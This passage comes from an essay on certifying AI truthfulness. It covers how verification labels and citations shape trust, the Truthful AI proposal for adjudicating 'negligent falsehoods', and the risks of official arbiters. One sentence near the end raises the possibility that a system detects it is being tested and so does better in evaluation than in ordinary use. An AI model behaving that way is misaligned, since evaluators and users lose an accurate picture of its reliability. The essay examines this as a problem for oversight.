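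This reaction can be rational. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and checkers mark 25 of those as false. Of the 75 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so a reader should raise their confidence in an unmarked headline from 50% to about 67%. Readers go wrong if they assume that the checkers looked at more headlines than they did. Marking some true headlines as true removed the effect, because a missing label could then mean that nobody had checked the headline.

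The participants were American online workers who made hypothetical choices, so the exact percentages may not carry over to AI systems. The result still favours Jülich's rule that a system must mark its unsupported cases "Undetermined". If the dosing system only put warnings on doubtful recommendations, doctors might assume that recommendations without warnings had been approved.

Two studies from 2025 tested AI answers with citations, which are closer to a "verified" answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Yifan Ding and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random, and people who checked them trusted the answers less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found in a large American sample that links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when they were wrong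 or invented. Highlighting the system's confidence in its answers lowered people's trust in them, whether that confidence was high or low.

A citation is much weaker than a proof, so we can't infer from these studies how people would respond to a formal certificate. Kekatos and colleagues list the effect of certificate strength on non-experts as untested, and write, "A guarantee no non-expert can interpret has no democratic value." Researchers could begin by showing doctors the same recommendation with different labels, such as "certified" and "the formula's result is above 30", and asking how likely it is that the patient's kidneys work well enough. If "certified" produced much higher estimates, that label would be misleading even though the certificate was valid.

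Kekatos and colleagues also relay a 2026 objection from J. Chan and colleagues that a claim can follow logically from true premises and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. For example, "the official label lists no interaction between these two drugs" may be true and certified, but a patient will probably take it to mean that the combination is safe, when perhaps nobody has tested it.

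### Certifying truthfulness itself

Users tend to read a certificate as a sign of truth, so one could try to certify truth directly. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes institutions to do this. Adjudication bodies would rule on individual challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether whole systems were reliably truthful.

"Truthful AI" distinguishes an honest system, which states only what it believes, from a truthful one, which states only what is true. The paper favors truthfulness as a standard because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, and because a rule about honesty could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. It also argues against making the standard depend on whether a statement caused damage, since tracing the damage would be slow and expensive.

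Because no system can be right every time, the proposed standard would prohibit only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a system states that the bedridden man's kidneys clear at least 30 mL/min. An adjudicator would need a direct measurement to find this false, and would then have to decide whether a good system would have seen the problem. The statement was probably negligent if his records mentioned a year in bed, and was an honest error if they didn't. A formal checker would accept the calculation in both cases, so the proposed standard comes much closer to what the doctor wants to know.

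But people could dispute each of these judgements, and somebody has to decide what counts as "unacceptably likely". The standard also depends on what current systems can do, so a mistake that none of them could recognise would not violate it. Evans and colleagues expect the standard to rise as systems improve.

Certifying a whole system is harder still. If evaluators pick 299 of its statements at random and find no falsehoods, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its statements are false, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. But they would have to establish that all 299 are true, and the result would hold only for similar questions. The PIP case also suggests that good results may not carry over to ordinary use if developers know when the evaluators are coming, or if a system can detect that it is being tested.

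NTIA mentions a concern that compulsory certification could protect large companies from smaller competitors, and considers requiring certification for every AI system impractical. Evans and colleagues worry more about the institutions that judge what is true. Every way of making that judgment produces errors, and a political group that gained control of an official arbiter could use it for censorship or propaganda. Even without a takeover, people might stop questioning whatever the arbiter had approved.

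To reduce these risks, they would target only egregious untruths, allow AI systems to propose unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators too closely to past rulings. These limits seem sensible, but the allowance for unconventional theories may be hard to apply, because a false claim can often be reworded as a theory. The proposal looks most workable for claims that measurement can settle, like the one about the man's kidneys. It looks much riskier for a claim that a minister took bribes, since the government that appoints the adjudicators may have a stake in the answer.
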